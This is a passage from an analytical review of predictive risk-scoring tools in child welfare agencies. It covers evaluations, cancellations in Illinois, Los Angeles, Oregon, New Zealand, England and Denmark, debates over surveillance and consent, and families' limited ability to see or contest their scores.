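This omission weakens claims of overall benefit. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge they do not know the costs and benefits of an investigation. They argue that the AFST probably improved children's welfare because missing a child in serious danger is much worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. That is plausible, but they measure danger by later removals, some of which may have been mistaken. Rittenhouse and other colleagues are now studying how investigations affect children whose scores are close to the high-risk threshold, which should help fill this gap.

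Grimon and Mills estimate that their tool more than pays for itself. It cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. They assume it results in 20 fewer maltreated children, saving the public at least $62,500 each, or $1.25 million in total. The figure of 20 comes from the unplanned comparison of the worst-off 1 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that many of those children may already have been maltreated. They add that the tool would still pay for itself if the saving per child were only a quarter as large. The calculation leaves out what families lose through an investigation.

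Little is known about children's lives in the longer term. The Colorado hospital data cover at most 20 months after a child's first referral in the trial. The researchers originally planned to measure truancy and test scores for up to three years, but they noted in the AEA RCT Registry that they could not get access to school records. The Allegheny study follows removals for three to six months.

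None of the studies compared a predictive model with a good actuarial form for the same decision. They measure the effect of giving workers a score in addition to their usual information. An agency that already uses Structured Decision Making cannot tell from them how much it would gain by switching to a predictive model.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The Colorado county is about 92 percent White, and its median household income is about 15 percent above the national figure. It also screens in a much smaller share of referrals than the national average. Teams make the decisions there, and they have the details of the current call, which the model lacks. Grimon and Mills think the teamwork and the extra information may both have helped, because group discussion can correct individual mistakes and workers knew what they could add to the score. An agency where one screener works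 alone under time pressure might get a different result.

Allegheny has more diverse referrals, an unusually rich data warehouse and a default rule. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume that the same tool would have the same effect, especially without a default rule. They also note that unwarranted disparities in screening remained after the launch, at 6.2 to 7.2 percent.

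Eiermann's study covers far more places but includes only counties with at least 1,000 reports a year. This left out most of the 335 counties that had used scores during investigations, mainly smaller and rural ones. The effects varied between the counties he studied, and he could not explain the variation by their size, poverty, caseload or funding. He suggests it may depend on how caseworkers in each office use the scores, which national data do not record. Haim and Vaithianathan describe similar variation in an earlier study by Parker and colleagues. Within a single state, predictive models were associated with more investigations of poorer families in some counties and smaller disparities in others.

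## Tools that agencies rejected or withdrew

Allegheny County still uses the AFST, but governments elsewhere have dropped similar tools, several before any caseworker saw a live score. Such cancellations are common in government. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) reports research on 61 cancelled projects to automate official decisions in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. A cancellation does not by itself show that a model predicted badly, because agencies have also stopped when the law did not allow the tool, when nobody outside the supplier could see how it worked, or when a minister objected.

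### False alarms in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, the tool for open investigations described above, until December 2017. Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the tool. It usually predicts another confirmed finding of maltreatment, but the Illinois version predicted death or severe injury within two years, which is much rarer. The software searched the agency's files and scored this risk from 1 to 100 for each child named in an abuse allegation.

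Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes figures that the Chicago Tribune obtained under state public records law. The program assigned more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher of dying or suffering severe injury within two years, including 369 children, all under nine, whose probability was 100 percent. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. If the probabilities were accurate, at least 3,690 of those children would be expected to die or be severely injured within two years. All the states together report fewer than 2,000 maltreatment deaths a year, so the figure should have raised doubts, even though it also includes severe injuries.

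DCFS officials said the software also gave little warning of several prominent deaths. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, did not have a high score when she was found dead under a couch at home in April 2017. DCFS had investigated her family at least 10 times and had an open care plan for them. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme that December, telling the Tribune that it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

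Eckerd Connects replied that DCFS had supplied data with multiple errors. It said that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and was never a probability. It said it had corrected confusing wording on the agency's portal. It added that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the 150,000 or more cases it had analysed over two years.

That last point is fair, since a tool meant to find the most endangered children has to flag somebody. But if the score measured resemblance, showing it as a percentage chance of death was a serious mistake, and the people who saw that percentage were the least able to check it. The complaint about data is also plausible, because DCFS then set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations.

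We can't tell from the published figures, or from one missed death, whether the model ranked children well. The ranking would have been very good if the 3 percent of cases with the highest scores had included half of all the deaths and severe injuries, and worthless if they had included only 3 percent of them. DCFS could have asked for that number before signing, by having Eckerd score old cases whose outcomes the agency already knew. It had little incentive to ask, because it did not put the work out to bid. According to a Tribune passage quoted by a reader on Miller's site, state inspectors faulted the agency for classifying the deal as a grant, which avoided the rules on open bidding.

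Other states kept the tool. Saxena and colleagues cite a study in which the tool did not reduce later maltreatment, a finding that agrees with Eiermann's results across 121 counties.

### Los Angeles County and the arithmetic of rare events

Los Angeles County tested its first model on known outcomes, and people drew opposite conclusions from the result. The county's child protection agency worked with the software company SAS on Project AURA, which scored children for the likelihood of a death or other tragic outcome. The pilot ended in October 2014. In *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, a report to the county's elected supervisors, Nash (2017) describes the results as mixed. AURA correctly identified 171 children but also produced 3,829 false positives, and Nash feared that so many would overwhelm the agency.

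A columnist had called the same pilot a spectacular success. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM* gives the reason: the top 10 percent of scores, among families with an earlier referral, included 171 critical incidents, or 76 percent of all the deaths and severe injuries. If the two accounts describe the same 4,000 flags, the whole result looks roughly like this:

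| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or severe injury | 171 | 54 | 225 |
| Neither | 3,829 | 35,946 | 39,775 |
| Total | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |

Picking 4,000 referrals at random would have caught about 22 of the 225 incidents. AURA caught more than seven times as many, but about 96 percent of its flags were wrong. Most of those errors came from flagging far more referrals than there were incidents. A perfect model that had to flag 4,000 referrals would still have produced 3,775 false positives, only 54 fewer than AURA.

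Whether 4,000 flags are too many depends on what the agency does about each one. A supervisor might reasonably reread 4,000 files to find three-quarters of the most serious cases, but 4,000 emergency visits would be harder to justify. The county could have decided how it would respond to a flag before it commissioned the model.

Nash also objected that SAS owned the model and kept it closed, so nobody could see how the variables affected a score. He made the same complaint about Structured Decision Making, the county's manual system, but recommended keeping it, partly because researchers had validated it.

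Nash had another reason to doubt that a new model would help much, even if it was more accurate. Staff had not acted on many of the high ratings they already had from the manual form. The supervisors had asked for his report after the death of Yonatan A., an 11-year-old whose family the form had rated high risk in four investigations. Nash also reviewed investigations from 2012 to 2016 that preceded a death, near-death or other critical incident. In 167 instances, the form had rated the risk high or very high but the investigator had not substantiated the allegation. Staff opened a case in only five of them.

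After dropping AURA, the county joined a state project to build another risk model, one whose workings outsiders could inspect. It later began testing a "risk stratification" model in three offices. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) reports significant improvements in child safety from that pilot, then in its fourth year. The county did the analysis with researchers from the Children's Data Network, which had worked on the state model, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

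### Oregon's fairness correction

Oregon went further than Allegheny in trying to make its model fair, but later withdrew it. Like the first version of the AFST, Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, introduced in 2018, predicted two outcomes: removal within two years if the agency investigated, and a future investigation if it did not. The state used only child welfare records. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 4 for each outcome and was designed to give about 5 percent of children a 4.

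Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, did not expect that leaving out race would remove bias, so the model used race as a predictor. The developers set different score thresholds for different racial groups to bring the groups' error rates closer together. The table shows the effect on the removal model. The table's group names are the likely meanings of the codes BL, HS, NV and WA, which the state's technical account uses.

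| Group | False positive rate, before → after | False negative rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% → 21% | 36% → 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% → 21% | 29% → 27% |
| Native American | 34% → 27% | 24% → 30% |
| White and Asian | 16% → 20% | 34% → 30% |

The developers measured the imbalance by dividing the lower error rate by the higher one for every pair of groups and taking the lowest ratio. A value of 1 would mean equal rates. The correction raised this figure from 0.43 to 0.76, while overall accuracy fell from 81 to 79 percent.

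With the correction, the tool would have wrongly flagged fewer Native American families but missed more Native American children who were later removed. The correction had the opposite effect for Black families, raising the false positive rate by six points. Whether this was fairer depends on whether an investigation helps or harms a family, and choosing a threshold can't answer that question. The correction also treated past removals as the correct outcomes, so it could not fix any bias in them.

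The model's scores seem to have predicted removal. When the state scored 144,166 children from past reports, it found that within two years courts had removed 55 percent of those with the highest removal score and 1 percent of those with the lowest.

In May 2022 the department told staff that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that officials cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities. A spokesman would not describe the disparities or say why the state was replacing the tool. He said that officials had long considered changing the process and that the algorithm could not work with the new one, Structured Decision Making.

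The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of the AFST. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had also asked the department about racial bias, and he described such algorithms as "untested". The state had checked its model against past cases, so the word is too strong for the model itself, but it reasonably describes the tool's effect on families. Oregon DHS's *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019) lists so many other changes at the time, including a centralised hotline and new staff, that the department expected it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one.

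Oregon closed its tool without publishing evidence that it had harmed anyone or widened a disparity. The Structured Decision Making form that replaced it is not clearly fairer, since researchers found racial bias in Queensland's version. The state has kept working on a second model, which helps decide when children in foster care can go home. Officials paused its pilot because of inadequate data, but Oregon DHS's *Use of Family Services to Limit Foster Care* (2025), a letter to legislators, says analysts were still refining the model after a peer-reviewed study of its fairness procedure.

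### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In 2012 New Zealand's government proposed using a model to find children at high risk of abuse before anyone had reported them. University of Auckland researchers, including Vaithianathan, had developed the model, and the Ministry of Social Development then examined a version using past births. The ministry's *Predictive Modelling* estimates that, among the 5 percent of newborns with the highest scores, about seven in ten would be the subject of a report by age 10, but only four in ten would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by then.

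Officials proposed testing whether the model would do as well with new births by scoring every child born in 2015 and following the children's records for two years, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*. About 60,000 children are born in New Zealand each year, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). Families would receive no additional services as part of the study.

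Anne Tolley, the new minister, stopped the study after a briefing in November 2014, and officials withdrew their application before an ethics committee had considered it. The public learned of this only in July 2015. The Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports her handwritten comment on the briefing papers, which included the words "children, not lab rats".

The minister objected that officials would be warned about a particular baby and do nothing. Ardern (2015), writing as the opposition's spokesperson on children in *Bennett's legacy a test for Tolley*, similarly described the plan as leaving high-risk newborns without intervention. This was an exaggeration. The ministry said that agencies would have responded to every report as usual, and that an independent safety board could have required action in very high-risk cases. In *Governing by the Algorithm*,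 a teaching case for public managers, Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022) also say that the minister understood the proposal differently from how the ministry had intended it.

The test still posed a real ethical problem, because acting on the scores would have spoiled it and not acting meant ignoring possible warnings. Researchers can avoid this dilemma by scoring children from old records, as in the study of New Zealand children born in 2011. However, old records cannot show whether agencies could link their data quickly enough for daily use, which the ministry also wanted to know.

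*Overhaul of Child, Youth and Family needs to be evidence-driven*, a commentary from the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, questioned whether the minister would allow evidence to be collected at all. A working group of officials had a better reason for caution than hers. It had advised against using the model to refer newborns until the teams who would help them had enough capacity and had shown that their help worked, and a more accurate model would not have met either condition.

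The ministry then planned a simulation in which social workers would decide old cases with and without a score. In AUT University's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015), Vaithianathan objected that the plan was too limited.

### England's test before use

In England, the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care spent 18 months building models with data from four local authorities, and set a standard for them before looking at the results. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a case closed with no further action would come back and escalate within a year. The researchers built four versions of each model, varying whether it used the text of social workers' reports and whether it used only earlier data to predict later cases. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) explains that every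 prediction concerned a point at which a social worker would be deciding whether and how far to intervene.

None of the models met the standard the researchers had set, that at least 65 percent of a model's flags should be right, according to Community Care's 2020 news report *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding text helped in some cases and hurt in others.

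The AFST would also have failed the 65 percent test, because a removal followed fewer than half of its flags in the version 2 test data. The English models missed a much larger share of cases. They identified about a fifth of the children at risk, while the AFST flagged just over half of the referrals that ended in a removal. The comparison is rough because the models were tested on different outcomes, but it suggests that not every model performs as poorly as the English ones. Jenny Coles, who led the association of children's services directors, noted that the study had not examined whether machine learning could ever work in this field.

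Hackney, a London council, bought a system from the company Xantura to identify families who might need early help. The council dropped the system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits".

### Denmark's legal obstacles and flawed model

Danish authorities and researchers made four attempts to build models for child protection between 2017 and 2022, but none reached full use, according to Ratner and Schrøder's *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*. Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, planned to combine records on all its families, including parents' unemployment and missed appointments with the dentist or health nurse. A caseworker would then offer voluntary help to families the model flagged.

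Privacy law required citizens' consent to merge the data, so Gladsaxe asked the interior ministry for an exemption. The ministry refused because it liked the idea and wanted to change the law for every municipality instead. In March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe's application in a plan aimed at so-called ghettos, where it hoped to detect vulnerable minority children. A public controversy over surveillance followed. Gladsaxe's managers had argued that their plan respected privacy because a computer would process most of the data without anyone seeing it, but this did not address the objection to the government combining the records at all.

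A separate research team developed Decision Support, a model inspired by the AFST. Two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tested it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, used a freedom of information request to obtain the model's weights. The raw score begins like this, followed by eight similar terms for past notifications, placements and interventions:

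raw score = 0.1175 + 0.0541 × (age − 9.63) / 4.83 + …

The developers divided the raw scores into ten equal groups to get a score from 1 to 10. Each year of age adds about 0.011 to the raw score, and each notification in the past 90 days adds about 0.044, so being four years older raises the raw score about as much as one more recent notification. Hansen and colleagues tested the tool on invented children. A 12-year-old reported for skipping school scored 7, while a newborn reported because of the parents' substance abuse scored 6.

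The target outcome probably explains much of this. The model counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the child was placed outside the home, was the subject of a severe new notification, or began a preventive measure. Preventive measures in Danish law range from foster care to a place in a youth club, and the developers' documents do not make clear which ones they counted. A severe notification could concern a crime by the child. These events are more common among teenagers, so the model learned to predict which children the authorities act on, but its score was presented as a measure of danger to the child.

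Some of the auditors' other criticisms are weaker. They stress that a 17-year-old with no notifications would score 8, but the tool scored only children who had been the subject of a notification. They also suspect that the developers overstated the model's accuracy by standardising the variables before separating the test data. With about 120,000 notifications, that mistake alone would have changed the averages used for standardising very little. The auditors could not measure its effect because the developers declined to share their code and evaluation results.

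In the pilot, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect got a score of 1 from the model and 9 from the social worker, who did not change it. In another case, a social worker raised a 16-year-old's score from 4 to 8 after seeing the model's 10. Staff changed their assessments in 21 percent of cases. Nobody told the families that an algorithm had scored them.

The researchers have since built a new version, but they paused plans for a further pilot after independent lawyers doubted that testing it on real cases was legal. Hansen and colleagues advise local governments against all algorithms of this kind. Their audit is strong evidence against the model they examined, but it cannot show that a model with a better target outcome would also fail.

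Most of these tools ranked reports or open cases. Japan developed a system for deciding whether to take a child into temporary custody, but shelved it in 2025.

### Causes of the closures

| Tool | How far it got | Main causes of its end |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Routine use | Unproven prediction, misleading scores, faulty data |
| Los Angeles (AURA) | Pilot | Too many false alarms, supplier secrecy |
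| Oregon | Routine use | New screening process, concern about race, political pressure |
| New Zealand | Proposal | Minister's ethical objection |
| England (What Works) | Research test | Weak prediction |
| Gladsaxe | Proposal | No legal basis, loss of public trust |
| Danish Decision Support | Pilot on 208 cases | Legal doubts; auditors later found a poor target outcome |

Simple checks would have caught the worst faults before any family was affected. In Illinois, multiplying the displayed probabilities by the number of children would have shown how large the error was. The Danish developers could have tested their model with data for a few invented children, as the auditors did once they had its weights and score cut-offs. Gladsaxe should have obtained a legal opinion before developing a model. In Illinois and Denmark, outsiders found the problems only after using public records laws,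 which suggests that secrecy delayed their discovery even where it did not cause them.

None of the closures in the table was based on measured harm to children or families. The tools in England, New Zealand and Gladsaxe were not in live use, so they had no effects on families to measure. Illinois had good reasons to stop, because caseworkers were overwhelmed and the tool had not anticipated a death, but it had no comparison with families handled without the scores. Oregon had used its tool across the whole state and could have learned the most from such a comparison, but it gave no figures when it switched to another system.

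## Arguments for and against scoring families

Before anyone knew how well the models would work, critics in New Zealand and Denmark objected to scoring families. They doubted that a government should do it at all, so a more accurate model would not have satisfied them. Supporters reply that child protection workers already predict which families are dangerous, and that a model helps them predict better.

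### Comparing models with people

Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, make this argument for the AFST. It has four steps:

1. An agency has to decide what to do about every referral, so its staff estimate risk whether or not they have a model.
2. People make these estimates inconsistently and with known biases, such as looking only for evidence that supports a first impression.
3. A predictive model makes fewer errors than professionals or manual forms, and its error rates are easier to measure.
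4. The agency should therefore compare the model's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, and use the model if it comes out ahead.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Dare and Gambrill stated the third as fact before the county had any results from the hotline. The California prototype described above identified more of the children who later entered foster care than Structured Decision Making did, but no trial has compared a model with a good manual form in daily use.

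Richard Gelles, a professor of child welfare, told The Chronicle of Social Change that checklists are no better than chance, and that workers can choose a risk level first and then fill in an actuarial form to match. He also said that workers already profile families by race and income. His claim about chance is exaggerated, since consensus checklists do slightly better than chance and actuarial forms do better still. But *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that a caseworker admitted overriding Structured Decision Making "all the time" to get a different response. Workers cannot easily manipulate a score that software computes from stored records.

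Dare and Gambrill go further than their four steps when they write that it is "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument. Suppose an agency could predict removals better by reading every parent's private messages. Most people would reject this because accuracy is not all that matters. Dare and Gambrill's own conditions reflect this, since they want the county to restrict who sees the scores, respond with support instead of punishment, and keep adequate staff. They also ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows.

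How good a risk-scoring model looks depends on what it is compared with. It may look better beside one hurried screener than beside a well-staffed team with time to read the file.

In 2026 FREOPP, an American think tank, made a newer case for scoring families, arguing that most failures in child protection are "failures of recognition" because the warning signs are scattered across separate records. Scattered records explain some deaths, but Nash found that staff in Los Angeles had often failed to act on high ratings from a manual form. FREOPP accepts that technology cannot make up for weak supervision or a shortage of services.

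### Surveillance of poor families

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the surveillance critique widely known in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). According to this critique, the tool treats poverty as evidence of bad parenting, because poorer families leave more records and so get higher risk scores. Investigators then visit and create further records, and parents who fear this avoid services they need.

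Supporters answer that the AFST runs only after someone has called about a child, and that screeners could already look up the same records. Dare and Gambrill therefore regard it as a more effective way to do something the law already permits. They add that the strength of this argument depends on how much a diligent screener could have found. In practice, few screeners had time to study every record on every adult in a household, which unintentionally gave families some privacy.

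Vaithianathan has questioned whether such privacy is worth keeping, telling The Chronicle of Social Change that it may be "protecting people who shouldn't be protected". It no doubt protects some abusive parents, but an agency can't search only their records because it doesn't know in advance which parents are abusive.

The studies in Allegheny and Colorado found no overall rise in investigations, which counts against the simplest form of the critique. A separate worry is that scoring may lead states to keep more records about families. FREOPP recommends that states keep screened-out referrals and old investigations for analysis instead of deleting them. If Pennsylvania followed this advice and stopped deleting unfounded reports, it would hold more information about parents whom no investigator had found at fault.

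### Making an unjust system more efficient

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts argues for abolishing the child welfare system. In Stapleton and colleagues' summary of the abolitionist critique, agencies police poor, Black and Indigenous families, and the support they offer is largely superficial. If this is right, a better model would make agencies more effective at harming families, and removing bias from the model would not help much.

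On race, Dare and Gambrill accept that biased records make predictive policing dangerous, because it sends officers back to search the same young men. They think the AFST is different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and to help. A mother in Stapleton's study gave an account that conflicts directly with this view. She said that she called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child.

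Whether investigations do more good than harm is partly a factual question, and the trials did not measure the harm. The Michigan research on placement suggests that foster care can benefit some children, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that support is only a pretense, but the research does not show that the agency treats families justly.

Someone who accepts much of the critique could still want a score used to identify families the agency should leave alone. In the workshops, one parent wanted to reform the agencies and abolish the models, while two agency managers wanted to abolish the agencies and keep the tools. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted it much smaller but not abolished.

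### Group statistics and individual families

Another objection, which would apply even in a just system, is that the state needs a reason to intrude that concerns the particular family. A score is based on what happened to other families with similar records, so it can't provide that reason. A parent in the workshops said it was unfair to treat her as a likely case because six in ten of her neighbours had had a case.

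Defenders of scoring usually point out that all prediction generalises from other cases. An experienced caseworker who worries about a baby in a home with heavy drug use is also thinking of earlier families. But the caseworker can also find out whether this baby has a sober grandmother in the house, which the model cannot do.

For the AFST, the call usually provides a reason specific to the family, and the score helps the agency decide which calls to act on. The objection is stronger when the allegation is weak and the family's record is long. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a supporter's 2023 blog post, the designers wanted screeners to focus on future harm instead of whether a call meets the current definition of maltreatment. When staff don't consider the allegation in a high-risk referral to be abuse or neglect, the default investigation is based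 mainly on the family's past and on what happened to other people.

### Spending on prediction or on help

The legal scholar Stephanie Glaberson calls predictive models a way of "coding over the cracks" in a system that needs more basic repair. Emily Keddell, a social work scholar, warned in New Zealand that a model can make a social problem look like the failing of individual families. Parents in the workshops made the point about money, and one said that what developers earn could pay for housing.

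Stapleton and colleagues report that Allegheny's developers received more than $1 million. The Colorado tool cost much less. A caseworker in the study said that a Californian mother with one or a few children gets $300 to $400 a month in welfare. At $400 a month, $1 million would double the payments to about 200 such families for one year. That would matter to those families, but it would not change a county's level of poverty.

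The argument is stronger when it concerns larger budgets. The same caseworker said that foster parents in the county receive at least $1,000 a month for a child. An agency could spend more of its money on keeping families together whether or not it uses a model.

### When a score leads to an offer of help

Hello Baby, Allegheny County's programme for families with newborns, uses a score to decide which families to offer intensive support. It began as a pilot in September 2020, when the county had been discussing the use of data with families and workers since 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020).

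*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes how families enter a county's prevention services. Staff at the birthing hospital tell the mother that the county will use its records to decide which services she qualifies for, and that she can opt out. The model runs six weeks after the birth. All families can use the basic services, and the 5 percent with the highest scores qualify for the most intensive tier. A community organisation contacts these families, who must agree before they enrol. Parents can also request these services without a score, and a doctor or midwife can refer a family.

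The developers tested the model on 13,155 births. For every 1,000 births, the results work out roughly as follows:

| | Removed before age three | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% of scores | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 8 | 942 | 950 |

If the county sent investigators to the 50 highest-scoring families because of their scores alone, 40 would go through an investigation even though no removal would have followed. If a community worker offered help instead, the same errors would do much less damage, because most of those 40 families would lose little and some might welcome the help.

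That holds only if families can refuse safely and the offer never becomes evidence against them. In its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county promises never to use the scores in hotline screening or investigations. Service providers learn which tier a family qualifies for but do not see its score. The county admits, though, that a caseworker could guess a family's risk from the services it uses. When Michael Veale, one of two outside reviewers, asked the county to consider a binding public pledge against expanding the system's purpose, it replied that a local task force would examine such issues. A future director could drop an ordinary policy much more easily than a binding pledge.

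#### The dispute over consent

Putnam-Hornstein told TalkPoverty (2019) that the process is "truly voluntary from start to finish". NCCPR argues that including families unless they opt out fails the criteria in one of the programme's own ethics reviews. Part of the disagreement is about which step needs consent. Enrolment is voluntary, but the programme scores a family unless a parent objects within weeks of a birth. A parent who misses that deadline can still refuse the services but will already have been scored.

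Dare and Gambrill wrote in 2017, before Hello Baby existed, that a call about a child gives an agency some reason to look at records without consent, but a birth does not. The argument for seeking consent is therefore stronger for Hello Baby than for the AFST, even though a high Hello Baby score has milder consequences.

The county could score only parents who opt in, but it might then miss those who most need help. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) reports that new mothers with complex needs often hesitate to ask for help if they think child welfare may get involved.

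Explaining the score honestly can also frighten people. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that workshop participants approved of offering young mothers home visits. But they saw a threat in telling a mother that mothers like her have a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. One in five is also the removal rate in Hello Baby's top group. The county's script has staff tell parents that a model estimates their likely involvement with child welfare (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020). That is the right choice, because parents cannot consent to something the county hides, but it may reduce enrolment.

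#### Whether the help works

The model identifies high-risk families better than simple rules do. Children in its top 5 percent were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. Choosing the same number of families at random from those on Medicaid, or choosing teenage mothers, gave ratios of about 3.

Finding these families protects their children only if the services work. Vaithianathan and colleagues, two of whom receive continuing funding for work with the county, say officials are still designing a programme for such high-need families and that evaluating it is the next step. They also cite a review of randomised trials that found only two prevention programmes with a significant effect on maltreatment, and later versions of those programmes have had weaker or inconsistent results. Hello Baby has not yet been shown to pass Dare and Gambrill's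 asthma test.

New York City's experience suggests that families may not separate help from scrutiny as clearly as officials do. *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) draws on more than 1,200 pages of documents about a model used by the city's child protection agency, and on three interviews with each of 12 Black parents. Several parents said that being flagged had raised their priority for public housing. Parents also said they felt judged through the services they had to accept and their dealings with caseworkers. Their accounts show how a family might experience an offer of help from an agency that can also take its children, but not which decisions the model influenced, because the parents could not see the scores.

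### What parents and workers said

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families with experience of the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uneasy about algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) reports that they also objected to the tools' focus on families' deficits and questioned the bias in the data. Brown and colleagues recommended more transparency and better communication.

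The researchers, who included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, worked with a child protection agency. Stapleton and colleagues point out that workshop participants were asked about particular design choices but not whether agencies should use the models at all.

Stapleton's team asked that question in seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen said they were parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work, with some overlap. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. In each workshop the researchers explained how the models work, led an hour's discussion, and then asked everyone to propose changes. Of the 32 people who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

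Parents and workers agreed more than the researchers had expected. The only former foster youth among the participants, who now runs a private agency, said that six open cases in a family's file mean the system failed six times to help. In her view, the records measure the agency more than the parents. Other participants proposed using the same data to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and the people who make reports. Two agency employees suggested a tool that would show teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family and where to send it for help.

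Many of the other proposals needed little or no technology:

- smaller caseloads, better pay and training, and decisions by teams
- money paid directly to families
- changes to the laws on mandatory reporting and on ending parents' rights
- manual checklists, though several workers said that colleagues manipulate them

Participants wanted agencies that keep their models to set strict limits on use, check regularly for racial bias, and give families a say in whether and how to use the models. Some liked the idea of using scores to direct help, but others feared that any label from the agency would bring stigma and more surveillance.

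Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models at all. Their workshops are good evidence of what some well-informed people object to and why, but weaker evidence for that conclusion. The team recruited through personal contacts and a parents' organisation, so people with strong views may have been more likely to join. The study also includes almost nothing from people who were in the system as children, some of whom may wish someone had investigated sooner.

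### Disagreements about facts and about values

Further research could settle several of these disputes.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Does a score improve decisions more than smaller caseloads or a good manual form? | A trial that assigns offices to each at random |
| Do families avoid services because they fear being scored? | Use of services before and after families learn about a model |
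| Does Hello Baby protect children? | Offers made at random when more families qualify than the programme can serve |
| Would cash do more good than services? | A trial that gives eligible families one or the other |

Researchers could also test whether families who use public services are reported more often than equally safe families who don't. In its reply to its reviewers, the county calls over-surveillance "a valid concern" but describes any such effect as "empirically trivial", citing a single 2017 paper. Many parents share this concern, and one paper is weak evidence for dismissing it.

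Even perfect data would not settle some other disputes. In the AFST test results above, about half of the flagged referrals did not end in a removal. Two officials could accept that figure and still disagree about whether finding the referrals that did end in removal justifies investigating the ones that did not. Better evidence about the harm of investigations would narrow their disagreement, but each would still have to decide how to weigh a family's privacy against a child's safety.

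Child Welfare Monitor defends scoring parents on facts they cannot change, arguing that a parent's control over a factor "has nothing to do with its relevance to the risk". This is correct about prediction, but parents who object to being judged by their neighbourhood are questioning what the state may fairly hold against a person, and making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection.

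People also disagree about who should decide whether to score families. Agencies have usually decided to build a model, then consulted families about the details. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system and blocked it.

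## What families can learn and contest

A parent who wants to contest a risk score has to know it exists, see it, and find someone with the power to correct it or to change the decision it influenced. In Allegheny County, anyone can learn that the hotline uses the AFST, but parents cannot find out their own family's score. In New York City, officials do not tell parents when a model has flagged their case.

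### Scores that parents cannot see in Allegheny County

Allegheny County withholds AFST scores from parents, investigators and courts. In its 2019 FAQ, the county's Department of Human Services said it was considering whether to change this policy. The county's current web page on the AFST gives no procedure for requesting or disputing a score.

The Associated Press investigated the tool in 2022. In the full version of the story, the Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Pittsburgh lawyer Robin Frank recalls a judge demanding to know a family's score. The county resisted because it did not want the number to influence the case. Some of Frank's clients ask whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance, and she cannot tell them.

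Erin Dalton, then the county's human services director, opposed giving parents their scores because it might discourage people from seeking services. Her worry is reasonable, but Frank's clients already suspect that using services counts against them, and they cannot find out whether they are wrong while the scores are kept secret.

Other agencies disagreed with Allegheny. Douglas County, Colorado, told the Associated Press that it would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County, also in Colorado, was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores if it adopted it, because a manager there thought it unethical not to. Oregon kept its scores to itself. More than a year later, an ACLU lawyer still knew of no agency that told parents or their lawyers the score, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

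The Associated Press obtained an unpublished analysis in which the AFST's developers found "no statistically significant effect" on the racial gap in investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues later estimated that the tool had narrowed the gap. A family's lawyer who had only the county's public statements in 2022 could not have known how uncertain this evidence was.

### New York City's model for open investigations

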